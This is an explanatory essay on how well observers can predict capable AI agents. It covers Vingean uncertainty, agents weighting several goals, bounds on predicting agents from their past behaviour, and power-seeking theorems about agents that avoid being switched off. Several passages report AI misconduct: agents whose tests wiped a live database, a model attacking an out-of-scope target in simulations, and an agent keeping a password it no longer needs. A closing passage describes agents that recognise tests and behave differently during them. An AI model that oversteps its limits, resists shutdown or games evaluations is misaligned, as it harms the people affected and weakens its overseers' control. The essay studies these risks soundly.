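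### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

An observer watching a more capable agent becomes less sure what the agent will do and more sure how things will end. Arbital, an online reference work, calls this *Vingean uncertainty*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. When Vinge tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence, his editor replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Anyone who could predict every move by Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves.

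Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and an observer gives each a 5% chance. RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those same probabilities, so the observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs. But the observer expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A strange move by Deep Blue is also probably good for a reason the observer missed, while a strange move by RandomBlue is probably just bad.

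So an observer can know something about the outcome that isn't in any forecast of the individual moves. Very simple, closed games such as noughts and crosses are an exception, because the observer already knows the best moves and can predict both the play and the result.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky's confidence that he will reach the airport depends on his friend's goal and competence, and also on the friend knowing the city. With AI systems, each of these can be wrong:

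- The goal may be different from the one the observer has in mind. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests.
- Competence may have gaps. Observers knew that KataGo was trying to win and was stronger than any human, but it still lost to an attacker that amateurs could beat.
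- The agent may not know its environment. In the reconstructed Replit incident, agents that were trying to fix a bug didn't realise that the tests would wipe the live database.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that such predictions aren't strange, since they work for any control system. Somebody who sets a thermostat to 20°C knows what the temperature will be next week, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The example shows that the prediction depends on a reliable link between goal and result rather than on intelligence. That link can break in ordinary ways, such as when someone leaves a window open in January and the boiler can't keep up.

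Chess programs and thermostats make goal-based prediction look better than it is, because few people care how they get their results. The supervisor of an office agent also has to care about the steps the agent takes.

### When an agent has several goals

Suppose a planning agent has to balance speed, cost and caution. It has three plans, which it scores out of ten on each, with higher scores being better:

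| Plan | Speed | Cost | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 9 |

The agent multiplies each score by a weight and picks the plan with the highest total. Its choice depends on the weights:

| Weights (speed, cost, caution) | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 5.33 | 6.00 | 5.67 | B |
| ½, ¼, ¼ | 6.25 | 5.75 | 5.25 | A |
| ¼, ¼, ½ | 5.00 | 5.75 | 6.50 | C |

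An observer who knows all three goals, all three plans and every score may still not know which plan the agent will choose, because the choice also depends on how the agent weights the goals. If the observer considers every possible set of weights equally likely, plan A has about a 28% chance of being chosen, B 39% and C 33%, so predicting B is only slightly better than guessing. With a single goal, there would be no weights to know, and the observer could predict the choice from the same table.

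The observer can still rule out some plans. The agent would never choose a fourth plan with scores of 4, 7 and 4, because plan B scores better on all three. The observer can also learn from past choices. An agent that chooses A must give speed at least 40% of the weight, which helps predict its next choice if the weights stay the same. They may not, because a sensible agent might care more about caution when spending somebody else's money.

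### How much an observer can learn by watching

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can prove about an agent's future choices after watching its past ones. Their main results rest on these assumptions:

- The agent acts as if it had a world model, an internal account of what causes what. They don't claim that it literally contains one.
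- The world model is "grounded", which means that it correctly gives the effects of each decision in the environment where the observer watched the agent.
- The agent chooses whatever its world model says will produce the highest expected utility, and the observer can measure that utility.

The agent then moves to a new environment. The observer can rule out a decision there if no world model that fits the earlier observations would lead the agent to make it. The agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

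In their medical example, an AI system chooses between two treatments and has learned how well each works on ordinary patients. Two patients in five have a particular level of blood pressure. A hospital now wants to use the system for people who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to that level. These are the success rates in the ordinary data and under two possible world models:

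| Patients | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All ordinary patients | 40% | 60% |
| Ordinary patients with that blood pressure | 50% | 100% |
| Everyone on the second drug, first world model | 20% | 80% |
| Everyone on the second drug, second world model | 80% | 40% |

Treatment 1 did better overall, and much better among the patients who already had that blood pressure. But the other three in five patients never had that blood pressure, so the data don't show how they would respond with it. The two world models make different assumptions about this and fit the earlier data equally well. For people on the second drug, the system will choose treatment 1 if it has the first model and treatment 0 if it has the second. The observer can't rule out either model, so the system isn't even weakly predictable.

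To rule out treatment 0, the observer has to assume the worst about the unseen patients, that treatment 0 would work on all of them and treatment 1 on none. Let q be the share of patients who already had the relevant blood pressure, and p₁ and p₀ the success rates of the two treatments among them. In this simple case, the condition Bellot and colleagues derive becomes

p₁q − [p₀q + (1 − q)] > 0

With q = 0.4, p₁ = 1 and p₀ = 0.5, the left side is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, so the test fails. With the same success rates, the test would pass only if q were above two-thirds.

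Watching the agent in more environments can help. Suppose the new patients will all have a certain diet as well as that blood pressure. In the first hospital, only 20% of patients have both, and the left side of the condition is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7. A second hospital already gives everyone the diet, and 70% of its patients have the right blood pressure. If the success rates are the same there, the left side is 0.7 − 0.65 = 0.05, so the observer can rule out treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues prove that, for each decision, the observer can use the environment that gives the tightest bound. But the additional environments have to be closer to the new one, because records from a hundred more hospitals like the first would leave q at 20%.

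If the observer knows that something will change but not how, no amount of earlier data can rule out any decision. The bounds also get looser if the system pursues its own idea of health instead of the measured one. If the two agree at least 90% of the time when the measurement shows success, the bound of −0.4 in the medical example falls to −0.64. If the observer doesn't know how the two measures of health are related, the earlier behaviour provides no information.

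These are worst-case results, and Bellot and colleagues didn't test them on a real AI system. An observer who has good reason to think one world model is more likely than another can still make a reasonable prediction. Inspecting the system's internal workings, which the results don't cover, might also improve the prediction. But the medical system has only two possible actions and one known goal, so a change of environment alone can make even a very narrow agent unpredictable.

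### Subgoals that many goals share

An observer who doesn't know an agent's goals may still be able to predict some of its subgoals. An agent booking a hall and one renewing a library card both need to stay signed in to their user's email. Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) made a much more general argument about highly intelligent agents. Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, holds that certain things, typically survival, resources and better technology, help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the summary "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead" from Stuart Russell.

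*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a mathematical version of the claim in its title. A simplified example shows how the proof works. An agent can either let someone switch it off permanently or go down a corridor to one of three rooms, where it will stay permanently. It cares only about its average reward in the long run, so its best choice depends only on which of these four final states has the highest reward.

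If a set of rewards makes being switched off the best option, swapping the reward for being switched off with the reward for one of the rooms makes the corridor the best option instead. There are three rooms to swap with, so for every set of rewards that favours being switched off, three favour the corridor. With 99 rooms, the ratio would be 99 to 1.

Turner and colleagues define the power an agent has in a state s as its ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

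POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for starting in s, which the agent can't change. γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a switched-off agent has a power of 1/2, and an agent in the corridor has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers. Going down the corridor therefore counts as seeking power.

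The result depends on several conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and actions, and the agent's rewards depend on which states it visits.
- The options on one side include a copy of the options on the other, as the three rooms include a copy of the single switched-off state.
- The agent follows an optimal policy, meaning that it never makes a mistake.
- The agent cares about the future. If it cares only about its next reward, and the rewards are random, it is as likely to choose one neighbouring state as another.
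- "Most" refers to possible reward functions, and it doesn't tell us which ones developers will use. A function that rewards an agent only for being switched off makes switching off optimal.

Real systems don't meet all of these conditions. Developers choose rewards for a purpose instead of drawing them at random, and they train a system until it does well enough, which is far from optimal. The trained system may also pursue something other than its reward, like the agent that collected keys. Turner and colleagues left trained systems to later research. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* reports that later theorems cover some policies that aren't optimal and agents that learn their own goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) objects that such theorems still make fairly specific assumptions about those goals, particularly that the agent adds up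 separate rewards over time. But it finds something importantly right in the idea, and expects the idea to predict behaviour better when agents could gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

Thorstad makes the more basic objection that an agent won't necessarily pursue power just because power would help it, let alone do so when the result would be catastrophic for people. He says he could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. In the earlier table, instrumental convergence would add a column for keeping options open. An observer could then work out which plans score well in that column, but not how much weight the agent gives it.

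Thorstad also asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, and it said no, giving sensible moral reasons. Its answer is weak evidence about what agents do. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, for example, GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked a target after concluding that the target was out of scope.

His objection is stronger against predictions of catastrophe than against modest predictions. A supervisor who doubts that an agent will seize power can still check whether it has kept a password it no longer needs.

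### Whether better world models make agents harder to predict

Predicting an agent from its goals also arguably gets harder as the agent improves. To forecast an agent's exact actions, an observer has to know its situation, its goals and what it expects each action to lead to. Those expectations come from its world model, and an agent that acts well in more kinds of situation generally has a better one. An observer with a worse world model can't reproduce the agent's expectations, so it can't reliably predict the agent's choices. The agent's goals also become harder to identify. An observer who can't tell what the agent expects to do with a password, for example, may mistake getting passwords for its final goal.

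This is a good argument against predicting exact actions, but supervisors rarely need to predict those. The passenger on the way to the airport is confident of getting there because the driver knows the city better than he does. A better world model may also make an agent's beliefs easier to guess. Dennett's method starts by assuming that a system believes the truth about whatever matters to its goals, and this assumption becomes more accurate as the system's world model improves. KataGo's losses were hard to foresee because it was wrong about the rings of stones.

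Dennett also argues that fewer interpretations fit a complex system than a simple one. A simple thermostat would work just as well if someone connected it to a water tank or a train, so its internal states could equally be about water levels or speed. But if the thermostat can also see people shivering, check the draught-proofing and shop around for boiler fuel, hardly any interpretation fits except that it is trying to heat a room. On this view, a broad agent gives observers more evidence about its goals than a narrow one, just as watching an agent in more environments tightened the bounds in the medical example.

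However, an agent with a better world model can also find options that the observer hasn't thought of. Suppose the observer knows that the planning agent gives speed, cost and caution equal weight, and so predicts plan B, which has an average score of 6. If the agent finds a fifth plan that scores 10 on speed, 10 on cost and 2 on caution, it will choose that one instead, because its average is 7.33. The observer's prediction is wrong, even though it used the correct weights, because it didn't include the fifth plan. Mistakes in specifying the agent's goals also become more serious. If nobody gave the agent a score for privacy, a more capable planner is more likely to find a plan that does very well on the other three scores and publishes the customer records.

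A better world model may also help an agent recognise tests, as some models already do. If the agent behaves differently during tests, more tests of the same kind won't tighten the bounds.
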